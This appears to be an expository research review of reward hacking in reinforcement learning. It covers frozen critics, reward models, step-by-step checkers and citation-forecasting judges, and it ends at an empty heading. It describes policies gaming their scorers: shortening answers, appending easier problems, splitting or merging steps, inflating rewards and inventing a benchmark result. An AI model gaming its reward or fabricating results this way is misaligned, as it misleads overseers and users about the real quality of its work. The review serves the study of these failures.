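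One of the tasks was Game24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. After ordinary fine-tuning, a small model with 105 million parameters solved 44 per cent of the test puzzles. The critic began as a copy of this model and learned from 16,000 attempts that the program had marked. When the critic chose among eight attempts at the same puzzle, its choice was correct 94 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a random choice.

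Han and colleagues refit the critic on newly marked attempts after every policy update in one run, and kept it frozen in another. The frozen critic helped at first, and test accuracy rose to 49.3 per cent. At update 250, the critic's log-odds of a correct answer on the training puzzles were about 3, and 78 per cent of the answers were correct. By update 1,500, every answer in the batch was wrong, but the log-odds were above 80, which implies a chance of error below one in $10^{34}$.

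The table also includes three weaker critics, which the researchers refit in the same way:

| Critic | Correlation with success before the policy trained | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen** | 0.93 | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| **Refit** | 0.93 | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| **Refit, without the policy's latest guess at the answer** | 0.53 | 47.0% | 12.9% |
| **Refit, copied network not adapted to prediction** | 0.65 | 51.7% | 13.4% |
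| **Refit, starting from a random network** | 0.43 | 37.9% | 4.1% |

Training a frozen critic on more attempts beforehand did not prevent the collapse. Refitting did not fix a weak critic either. It changed only the top layers, so it could not easily recover relevant information that the lower layers had not captured. When the researchers refit the whole network, training stayed stable but accuracy peaked at 49.7 per cent.

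The frozen critic's gradient was useful near the original policy. Han and colleagues moved that policy once along the gradient, without further training. Game24 accuracy rose by more than 4 points when the policy moved a quarter or half as far as it does in a successful training run, but did not improve when it moved the full distance. On Countdown, a similar puzzle with a different target each time, moving the full distance still raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so how far a policy can safely follow a frozen critic depends on the task.

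Ordinary tests of a critic may also miss differences that matter in training. The researchers compared their preferred critic, which makes a prediction at every position and averages the predictions, with one that averages its information first and makes a single prediction. On the same answers, the two were equally accurate and implied similar updates, but the policy trained on the first reached 58.2 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent for the second. When the researchers swapped the critics at update 250, each policy moved to the level associated with its new critic.

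Developers still have a reason to train on a learned critic despite the risk. With a similar amount of computation, a method that used only the program's marks and no critic reached 47.3 per cent on Game24, 11 points below the method with the refit critic. On logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, the difference was only half a point.

### A frozen critic as the only reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, had more success with a frozen critic. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems for 800 steps in the usual way, with a program checking the answers. Its critic learned from 563,200 checked answers. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's target at every token was the final result, so its prediction approximated the chance that the answer would be correct. They then froze the critic at step 800 and went back to the policy from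 step 700. They trained that policy further without the checking program, using the critic's prediction at the last token as the reward.

Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, this critic scored the correct one higher 96 per cent of the time. Much of that accuracy came from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. When both attempts were at the same problem, the figure was 84 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a rule that picks the shorter attempt. The critic's figure fell to 75 per cent among attempts that finished within the length limit.

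The critic also scored long answers too low. Long answers to these problems are wrong more often, but that explains only part of the gap in scores. Among correct answers, the average score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that finished within the limit. Among incorrect answers, it fell from 0.37 to 0.17. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing shorter answers, without getting more of them right.

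When Li and colleagues used the critic's score directly as the reward, the policy effectively stopped reasoning, and its answers became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps. The average score went from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it. Accuracy on separate test problems fell by 17 points in 100 steps and by 32 points in 230. This run used an earlier policy and critic and a different length limit, but with the later pair, answers also shrank, by 35 per cent in 87 steps.

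**The corrected score.** The researchers then tried to remove the length bias. They divided answers into ten groups by length and calculated how far each group's average score differed from the average for answers with the same outcome. Subtracting that difference gives long answers a bonus and short ones a penalty. They trained four policies with different amounts of correction, and measured the strength of each correction as a fraction of the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers. The accuracies are for AIME 2026, a competition with 30 problems:

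| Strength of correction | Change in answer length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| **16%** | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| **34%** | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| **56%** | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policies started at 21.2 per cent, and training on checked answers peaked at 25.0 per cent. The strongest correction produced the best result in the paper, but later gave the worst result in the table. Each problem on this test is worth 3.3 points, but the strongest correction still had the highest peak after Li and colleagues adjusted for the luck of picking the best of many noisy measurements.

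The error that the policy exploited was probably in the correction itself. For the same raw score, the full correction rated answers in the longest group 0.24 higher than answers in the shortest. As that policy deteriorated, the average number of times it stated its answer in a response rose from 1.8 at the start to 68 by step 250. Throughout the run, the critic's average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate on the training problems, so a developer comparing those two averages would have seen little wrong.

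**A yes/no reward.** The method that held up gave the policy 1 if the corrected score was above a threshold and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > 0.5215\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the critic's score and $b(\ell)$ is the correction for an answer of length $\ell$. Li and colleagues set the threshold using 512 checked answers, so that the rule would accept the same share of them as the program did. The rule agreed with the program on 93.4 per cent of those answers.

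The averages above suggest why this helped. Shortening a typical long correct answer raises the raw score from 0.61 to 0.92, but with a threshold near 0.52 both versions earn a reward of 1. Shortening a wrong answer raises its score from 0.17 to 0.37, but both versions earn 0. The length correction still matters for answers close to the threshold. When the researchers used a threshold of 0.6 with no correction, answers became 20 per cent shorter and accuracy fell by about 4 points in 100 steps.

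With both parts in place, three policies trained for 310 to 378 steps without collapsing. At step 300, one of them averaged 41.1 per cent on four tests, while a policy trained on checked answers averaged 41.8 per cent. The starting policy scored 40.0 per cent, so even training on checked answers added only 1.8 points. These results are good evidence that the yes/no reward is stable, but weaker evidence of how well it would guide a policy with much more to learn.

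The policies also slowly inflated this reward. At the start, the share of answers the rule accepted was about 1 percentage point higher than the share that were correct. By step 300 this gap had grown to 4.5 to 5.4 points. The true success rate on the training problems had risen by only 1 or 2 points, so most of the increase in reward was inflation. The critic ranked answers as well as before, but more wrong answers passed the threshold. When the program supplied the reward for a random half of the answers, the gap on the half scored by the critic was 2.6 points.

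### Why one frozen critic failed and another held

The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the runs within each paper help to separate the causes.

Han and colleagues' policy had access to the critic's gradient. A half-refined answer consists of tens of thousands of numbers, and the gradient shows how to change all of them at once to raise the prediction. Following it can quickly produce combinations that no earlier policy produced and that don't correspond to any sensible answer. Li and colleagues' policy had to write real tokens, and training used only the resulting scores, so the policy could exploit an error only after some of its answers had happened to benefit from it. This slows exploitation but doesn't prevent it, since the policy that stopped reasoning had no access to the gradient either.

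The evidence for the effect of capping the reward is better. Li and colleagues trained the same starting policy against the same critic, with almost the same settings, using either a continuous or a yes/no reward. Answer lengths stayed steady only with the yes/no reward. Limiting the range of scores is not enough by itself, since most of the critic's raw scores already lay between 0 and 1. The yes/no rule also gives the same reward to all scores on the same side of the threshold, and much of the length bias was in the differences between those scores.

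Han and colleagues trained the policy to raise the log-odds of success, which have no upper limit. They also tried having it raise the probability of success, which is capped at 1, but only with a critic that they kept refitting. The policy's best accuracy was then 4.0 points lower and its final accuracy 6.1 points lower, because the gradient of the probability shrinks when the critic is nearly certain. A cap therefore wastes information when the critic is reliable. Nobody has tested whether a cap would have kept the policy trained on the frozen critic from failing.

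Training length explains less of the difference in outcomes than the update counts suggest. Han and colleagues' run lasted 1,500 updates, about four times as many as the longest yes/no run, but the policy began exploiting the critic within a few hundred. Each update also used only 32 attempts, compared with 1,024 in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the policy that held up trained on more attempts in total. That policy had already trained for 700 steps on checked answers and had little left to learn, so it may have stayed close to the kinds of answer its critic had learned to score. Its reward was still drifting away from the truth at step 300, and a longer run might have ended differently.

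### Robots that search harder and do worse

An agent can exploit a learned scorer without any policy training. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied simulated robots that planned by search. At each moment, the robot considered 256 random variations on a plan from a policy that copied demonstrations. A scorer rated the variations, and the robot took the first action from their weighted average. Harder search put more weight on the highest-scoring plans. The scorer was a reward model trained on choices that people or a program made between pairs of recordings, rather than a critic trained on outcomes.

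In one task the robot had to open a drawer:

| | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied policy, no search** | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| **Hard search, perfect scorer** | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| **Gentle search, scorer trained on 300 human choices** | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| **Hard search, the same scorer** | 216 | 0 of 20 |

The failure came from the learned scorer, since the robot planned with an exact simulation of its surroundings and hard search worked with a perfect scorer. In a recorded attempt, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With a learned scorer, harder search also reduced the true return on three of the other four main tasks. On the fourth, opening a window, search helped however few choices the scorer had learned from.

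The usual test, accuracy on held-out choices, did not detect the problem. The scorer that kept the drawer shut predicted 97 per cent of the held-out human choices, more than any other scorer in the study. But the choices came from recordings of ordinary behaviour, and most were easy. The person could not choose in 55 of the 300 pairs, and control experiments suggested that the planner depended on the order of those close pairs. Another drawer scorer, trained on 500 choices made by a program, predicted 88 per cent of the held-out choices, but its ratings of the planner's own 256 options had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value.

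Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how far a scorer can mislead a search. If $\Delta$ is the true gain from favouring some plans over others and $\hat\Delta$ is the gain according to the scorer, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the plans and $s$ measures how unevenly the search weights them. Averaging the best $k$ of $N$ plans gives $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$. This is 1 for the best half of 256 plans and about 16 for the single best one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 typically lies a little under 3 standard deviations above the average. In the worst case, errors with only a fifth of the spread of the scores could therefore wipe out the whole gain from picking it. With more plans, this worst case gets worse, because $s$ grows faster than the top score does.

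This suggests it is more useful to test the scorer on the plans the search is choosing between. Bakshi and Bose compared the scorer's order with the true order for 100 pairs of such plans, and used the result to decide how hard to search. With the human-trained scorer, this check turned the search off, and the robot opened the drawer every time. The true order came from the simulator, which a real robot would not have. When the person who had trained the scorer judged the 100 pairs instead, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 attempts, because that person made some of the same mistakes as the scorer.

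Devoting half of the 500 available choices to the planner's own behaviour raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. Han and colleagues' refit critic benefits similarly because it learns from the policy's current behaviour. Most of the robot results come from only 10 runs, and the scorers were small networks.

### Valuing unfinished work at zero

In the other cases, the critic supplies only part of the training signal. Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot, described in the first section, learned better when the algorithm added the critic's prediction at the end of a truncated episode. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for an agent that operates phone apps. Some of its episodes ended early because of system crashes and similar faults. The agent learned faster and reached a higher final success rate when the algorithm assigned zero value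 to the rest of these episodes instead of using the critic's estimate.

The difference probably depends on how wrong a zero would be. A hopping robot receives reward for as long as it stays upright, so a zero ignores most of the reward it would have received. A phone task gives a reward of at most 1, at the end, and the researchers had chosen tasks the agent often failed. A zero is exactly right for every episode that would have failed. Beechey and colleagues suggest that a predictable, pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable estimate. They did not find that the agent caused crashes when the critic was optimistic. The comparison covers one model on eight tasks, so it is better evidence that their critic was inaccurate than that agents exploit truncation.

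In Li and colleagues' experiments, the results of training depended heavily on the critic. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the model's answers were unfinished, but by that point the critic could rank attempts at the same problem well. The yes/no reward gave an average test accuracy of 47.6 per cent, slightly above the 46.6 per cent from training on checked answers with the same limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.7 per cent of answers finished, and the critic could hardly rank attempts at all. That run used the raw score as the reward, and the score was on average about 0.4 too high from the first step. The policy's accuracy within the 1,024-token limit rose from 5.5 to 19.3 per cent, but its accuracy with room to reason fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent.

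### A critic that starts out wrong

A critic can also damage a policy before the policy can exploit it. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) investigated why language models stopped writing long chains of reasoning soon after training began. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so it gave no bonus for short responses.

The cause was how the critic was initialised. Developers often start with a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers. It tends to give an answer a low score because it is unfinished, and the score rises as more of the text appears. The algorithm treats each rise as evidence that the latest token was a good choice.

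Suppose the critic's prediction rises by $c$ with every token, whatever the token is. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token far from the end gets an undeserved advantage of

$$c\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) \approx 20c$$

while the same rises add only about $4.5c$ for a token with five steps left. Training therefore favours the early tokens of a response over the later ones, and Yuan and colleagues found that responses became much shorter. The model's accuracy on AIME problems ended at 5.6 per cent.

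The researchers solved this by training the critic before the policy. They kept the policy fixed, collected its responses and trained the critic on the final results until its predictions settled. This stopped the responses from collapsing. Beechey and colleagues had a similar problem with their phone agent, whose policy collapsed at once when the critic started with random predictions, some outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Starting every prediction at 0.1 prevented this, even without training the critic first.

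Other collapses are not caused by the critic's errors. Li and colleagues reviewed 74 of their own training runs and found that 23 of the 29 that made several policy updates from the same batch of answers became unstable, compared with 8 of the 45 that made one update per batch. The 23 included some runs whose rewards came from checked answers.

Once Yuan and colleagues had trained the critic properly, the policy did better when its training used the critic's later predictions than when it didn't. Accuracy reached 29.4 per cent with $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and 41.9 per cent with $\lambda = 0.99$, which relies heavily on the critic in long answers. The critic was trained on final results throughout.

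## What happens when a reward model forecasts distant results

Developers can check a critic against the rewards that arrive later in the same run. But a reward model may forecast something years away, such as how often other scientists will cite a paper, and the policy will have finished training long before anyone can count the citations. The best measurements of how far a policy can safely be optimised against a reward model come from simpler experiments, which used a second reward model's scores as the true value.

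### How far a policy can follow a reward model

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wanted to track true quality throughout training, but collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called the gold reward. They used it to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and measured how the gold reward changed.

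They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which means writing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. To measure how much they had optimised, they used the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. This is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

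$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold reward under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1 when $n$ is about 150 and has dropped to 0.66 by $n = 60{,}000$. The researchers settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they went up to 60,000.

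Gao and his co-authors blamed the fall in gold reward mainly on answers unlike any the small model had learned from. The optimiser's curse does not explain the fall, because if the small model's errors were random and followed a bell curve, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the small model's score but would never go down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the same explanation as Gao for reward hacking in general. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, but in Gao's experiments the penalty only acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from that point.

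Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. Some methods train the policy directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the reference.

The 2022 experiments also showed that reward models trained on more comparisons were harder to over-optimise, but the researchers found no clean rule for how much harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

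$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers and gives no information about which of the others are good. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $2M$ answers lies about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, so that is the most anyone can expect to gain from the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and small reward models trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest gold reward, while $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0 per cent. Over the full range of $M$, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40 per cent. The rule also suggests that a developer with ten times as many comparisons can safely choose among about ten times as many answers.

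These peaks come from tracking the gold reward and picking the best stopping point afterwards. A developer who won't see the true outcome for years cannot do that and must use the rule alone to decide when to stop.

### Forecasting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models to judge which of two papers had more citations. The models saw only the titles, abstracts and dates. The researchers built 720,341 training pairs, matched by field and date, from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. A judgement counted as correct only if the model chose the more-cited paper in both orders of presentation.

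The most accurate judge, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent accuracy on papers from the same period as the training data. It reached 83.1 per cent on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. The researchers used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, as the reward. Its accuracy was 77.3 per cent on the first set of papers and 80.9 per cent on the second.

The policy received the title and abstract of a recent paper and proposed several follow-up research ideas. The judge compared each idea with every other, and an idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward is always one half. The reward curve therefore cannot show whether the policy is learning to propose better ideas or just ideas the judge prefers.

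Tong and colleagues measured progress by having three other language models vote between an idea from the trained policy and one from the same policy before training. The 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5 per cent of these votes and a 4-billion-parameter policy won 76.5 per cent. But the larger policy still won 73.0 per cent when its reward came from a judge without the citation training, so 23 of the 31.5 points by which it had beaten an even split did not require citation data.

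Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that a judge of whole abstracts can pick up on fashionable topics or the phrasing of results. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from 0.32 or fewer to 40 or more, and trained a reward model to predict the class from the goal and the idea. It was right 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5 without special training, and was within one class 90.6 per cent of the time.

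They then trained a policy to propose ideas that this reward model placed in a high class. The reward model and the policy learned from separate sets of papers, to make memorised examples less useful. For 7,472 research goals, three language models saw the policy's idea beside the idea from the real paper and decided whether the policy's idea was impactful in comparison. The share of ideas they accepted was:

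| Judge | Before training | After training on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 52.6% | 81.8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 32.7% | 50.6% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 3.5% | 19.9% |
| **Majority of the three** | 30.7% | 51.7% |

All three judges preferred the trained policy, but they disagreed so much about how many of its ideas were good that the 51.7 per cent figure means little by itself.

Neither study checked the policy's ideas against later citations. Real citations helped to train and test the judges, but only on papers that already existed. Kale and colleagues also calculated a score that gives more weight to goals whose original paper had many citations, but those are citations of the original paper, not of the policy's idea. An idea can't be cited until someone has carried it out, but researchers could hide everything published after some date from the policy, ask it for ideas, and count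 the citations of later papers that happened to pursue them. This would miss ideas that no one else had.

The judges' accuracy on real papers is weak evidence that they can judge the policy's ideas accurately. Tong and colleagues built their pairs from papers with clearly different citation counts, whereas ideas that one policy proposes about one paper may differ only slightly. The scorer for the robot that failed to open a drawer was 97 per cent accurate on ordinary examples. Higher average accuracy does not make a judge safer to train against either. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that policies exploited the more accurate of two judges more often.

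One of Kale and colleagues' examples looks like inflation. The goal was to stop people from fooling face-recognition systems with photographs or masks. The trained policy's proposal included the claim that its method "achieve[s] state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with much less labelled data, although nobody had run the experiment. The proposals from earlier stages of training made no such claim. Kale and colleagues describe the new proposal as more concrete and more impactful. A single example can't show how often this happens, or that the reward model caused it, but inventing a result is an easy way to make an idea look likely to be cited.

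Even a perfect forecast of citations would be an imperfect measure of importance, because citations also depend on a field's habits and on how well known the authors are. A policy trained on such a forecast could learn to propose popular topics instead of important ones.

### Rewarding progress step by step

Developers can also ask a judge to score each step of a long task, hoping that good steps lead to a good result. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tried this on film trailer editing in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. A language model with 9 billion parameters did four separate kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The last kind, called Fine Cut, took the untrained model 87 turns on average.

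The outcome reward depended on the finished work, which the researchers compared with the real trailer, had a language model grade, or both. A different language model gave the process reward, by scoring every turn. For turn $t$ of attempt $i$, the policy learned from

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

where each term compares the attempt with other attempts at the same task. This $\lambda$ is the weight on the process reward and has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ of generalised advantage estimation. One policy trained with a weight of 0.5 throughout. Another had the same weight until update 20, after which the researchers reduced it to zero by update 30.

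With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The policy went on inspecting frames and calling tools, and often ran out of its allowance before handing anything in. After 50 updates, the results on tasks from other films were:

| | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
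| **Outcome reward only** | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| **Process reward, fixed weight** | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| **Process reward, reduced to zero** | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

In the shot-selection task, the fixed-weight policy scored 0.482, and a policy that selected every available shot would have scored 0.478. Inspecting the footage is useful, and the judge was probably right to reward it early on. The reward became a problem when the policy could get more approval by inspecting again than by finishing.

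Process rewards still helped with Fine Cut, even at a fixed weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because long attempts mix good and bad turns, and an outcome reward gives every turn the same credit. The policy whose process reward faded out kept some of the early benefit. But the researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, which they could see only by comparing it with an outcome reward. A developer who had to wait years for outcomes could not have made that comparison and would have seen only the rising curve.

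### Padding, splitting and merging

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical solutions step by step without access to the correct answers, then used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter policy. They tried different ways of turning the checks into a reward and found that the policy exploited each one differently.

The simplest reward was 1 if the checker's final verdict was favourable and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to pad its responses by attempting the problem and then appending a different one that it could already solve. The checker judged the second problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by rejecting any response that gave more than one answer or continued after the answer.

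**Splitting.** Another reward included the share of steps that the checker marked correct:

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is the final verdict. The policy cut easy arithmetic into smaller and smaller steps. One problem took it 19 steps early in training and 39 steps later. If one step is wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 94.7 to 97.4 per cent without any improvement in the mathematics.

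A third reward divided each step's mark by the number of steps, subtracted the average mark $\mu$ across all solutions, and summed the results. With $\mu = 0.05$, ten correct steps earn a total of $10(0.1 - 0.05) = 0.5$, while the same work written as one step earns $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$, so the policy began to write whole solutions as a single step.

With the format restriction in place, training on the simple yes/no verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4 per cent on six sets of problems, compared with 43.9 per cent for training on checked answers. As with the frozen critic that gave a yes/no reward, a coarse score left less to exploit than a detailed one. Rahman and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a solution that passes a careful check is usually right.

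### Scoring a chain by its weakest step

When the reward is a sum of step scores, every extra step with a positive score raises it, and nothing takes the gain back later as potential-based shaping would. One remedy is to score the whole chain by its worst step:

$$R = \min(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n)$$

Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their sum is 2.1 and their minimum is 0.3. Adding five trivial steps that score 0.95 each would raise the sum to 6.85 but leave the minimum at 0.3. Splitting the bad step doesn't raise the minimum if one piece still contains the error, and merging it with good steps doesn't either if the judge still notices the error. To raise the minimum, the policy has to repair the weakest step, which makes sense for a proof because one false step can ruin the rest.

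Jie Cheng and co-authors proposed this rule for training in the 2025 paper *Stop Summation*. They reported that training collapsed almost at once when it used sums, but not when it used the minimum.

The minimum step score is still an estimate, and the policy can raise it by making the worst step too vague to fault. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low, which is the optimiser's curse in reverse, and the error grows with the number of steps. This could again give the policy a reason to merge steps.

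### When an early signal can stand in for a late outcome

Recommender systems already learn from such forecasts. Netflix wants its recommendations to keep people subscribed, but people decide whether to renew weeks later and for many other reasons too. Its engineers explained in 2024 that they reward the system for earlier signs of satisfaction, such as finishing a season of a new series quickly. Some of these signs also take weeks to appear, so the engineers train models to predict the ones they haven't yet observed.

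Economists call such an early signal a surrogate. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out when it can replace the late outcome. If $W$ is the action, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome, the main condition is

$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

which means that once we know the surrogate, knowing the action tells us nothing more about the outcome. The action affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The link between surrogate and outcome must also be the same in the old data as in the new. In a Californian job-training programme, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

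Suppose a streaming service finds that 60 per cent of users who finish a series in their first week are still watching two months later, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Half of its users currently finish a series that soon. The service considers two changes, which are better matching, so that more people get a series they like, and autoplay, which starts the next episode unless the user stops it.

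| | Finish in the first week | Predicted to be watching after two months | Actually watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| **Better matching** | 70% | 48% | 48% |
| **Autoplay** | 90% | 56% | 40% |

People who finish because of better matching stay as often as earlier finishers did, so the condition holds and the forecast is right. Autoplay gets another 40 per cent of users to the end of a series they don't much like, and only 20 per cent of these extra finishers stay. Among everyone who finishes with autoplay, 42 per cent stay instead of 60. Staying now depends on how the service got people to finish as well as on whether they finished, so the condition fails.

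A test of the forecast could easily miss this. If 19 of 20 possible changes work like better matching and one works like autoplay, the forecast is too high by only 0.8 percentage points on average. But a system that picks the change with the highest forecast will choose autoplay, where the error is 16 points. Athey and her co-authors avoided this kind of selection because they were estimating the effect of a programme that had already run, which nobody had chosen from thousands of alternatives for its effect on early employment.

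## Whether an estimator that keeps learning removes the problem

Continued learning by the estimator seems useless in Stein's model but essential in Han and colleagues' experiment. In Stein's model, investors know how much managers borrow from next year's earnings, and managers borrow anyway. Han and colleagues found that their policy went on solving puzzles when they kept retraining the critic on the policy's latest attempts, but failed at nearly all of them when the critic was frozen.

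An estimate has a level, which is how high it is for the agent's current behaviour, and a slope, which is how much it changes when the agent behaves slightly differently. Comparing predictions with outcomes corrects the level, but the agent responds to the slope. An estimator that cannot observe what the agent changes can have the right level and the wrong slope indefinitely.

### Right on average, wrong at the margin

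Suppose an agent chooses how much of something to do, $a$. A fraction $w$ of its reward rests on the estimate $\hat V(a)$ and the rest on the true value $V(a)$. The agent stops adjusting $a$ when

$$w\,\hat V'(a) + (1-w)\,V'(a) = 0$$

Only the slopes appear here, so refitting the estimator until $\hat V(a) = V(a)$ at the agent's current choice does not affect the agent unless it also changes $\hat V'(a)$.

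In the earlier example, where Stein's manager borrows 1.65 a year, one more unit of borrowing should lower the share price by 2.5, the present value of its cost, but it raises the price by 5. Trusting investors would also overprice the whole company by 11.14 in the first year of borrowing. That error disappears once they expect the borrowing, but an extra unit still raises the price by 5.

Experience gives investors no reason to change how they respond to earnings. Earnings vary from year to year because the business does better or worse, and on average half of each surprise lasts. Investors' forecasts assume this, and later results confirm it. Investors never see a year that they know involved more borrowing than usual, so they can't compare one with an ordinary year.

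Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They compare such models to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model, even when a different one would do better. Retraining reaches a stable model if the data change little enough in response to each new version, but otherwise it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the best answer is 1/2.

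*How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) identifies the same gap in reinforcement learning. A policy that follows a critic's gradient uses only the critic's slope, but developers train the critic to predict the value itself. The paper proposes training the slope directly, using a learned model of the environment. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) builds on this idea and bounds the error in the policy's updates by the error in the critic's slopes. A small error in the predicted values does not ensure a small error in those updates.

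### How far managers and policies are alike

Most parts of Stein's model have a counterpart in training:

| Stein's model | Training a policy on a critic |
|---|---|
| **Fraction of shares sold early** | Share of the reward that rests on the estimate |
| **Weight investors put on current earnings** | Slope of the critic |
| **Hidden borrowing** | A sacrifice the critic cannot observe |
| **Borrowing that investors expect** | What a refit critic has learned about the policy's usual behaviour |

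Suppose a policy replaces the manager, and a critic that observes only reported earnings replaces the investors. If the policy starts by borrowing nothing, the first unit it borrows raises its reward by about 1.2, so training increases borrowing until it reaches 1.65. Refitting the critic during training changes the overall level of its predictions but not the incentive to borrow, so the policy ends up borrowing as much as the manager did.

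The comparison between a manager and a policy fails in some ways. A manager can work out how the share price would respond to a trick that no company has tried, whereas a policy trained on a critic's scores has to stumble on the trick before training can reinforce it. A manager might also behave well for several years to earn investors' trust and then exploit it. Ordinary training gives a policy no credit for this, because each update treats the critic as fixed.

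More importantly, a critic can receive as input everything the policy changes. Han and colleagues' critic received the half-refined answer, which towards the end of refinement contains nearly everything that determines the final text. If the policy moved its answers in a direction the critic overrated, the next batch contained such answers and the checking program marked them wrong. These answers differed from earlier ones in the critic's input, so refitting could lower its predictions for them alone. Correcting the predicted values at neighbouring points also corrects the slope between them. The researchers regularly tested the critic on the newest attempts and gave it extra training whenever it ranked them too inaccurately. Refitting worked much less well when they withheld the policy's latest guess from the critic.

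Developers who train in a simulator can give the critic information that the policy will never have. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, compared a critic that receives the full state of the environment with one that receives only what the policy does. For each, they derived a limit on how far training could fall short. Because different situations can give the restricted critic the same input, its limit includes error terms that the limit for the full-state critic does not. The proof covers only linear critics.

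### Retraining between rounds

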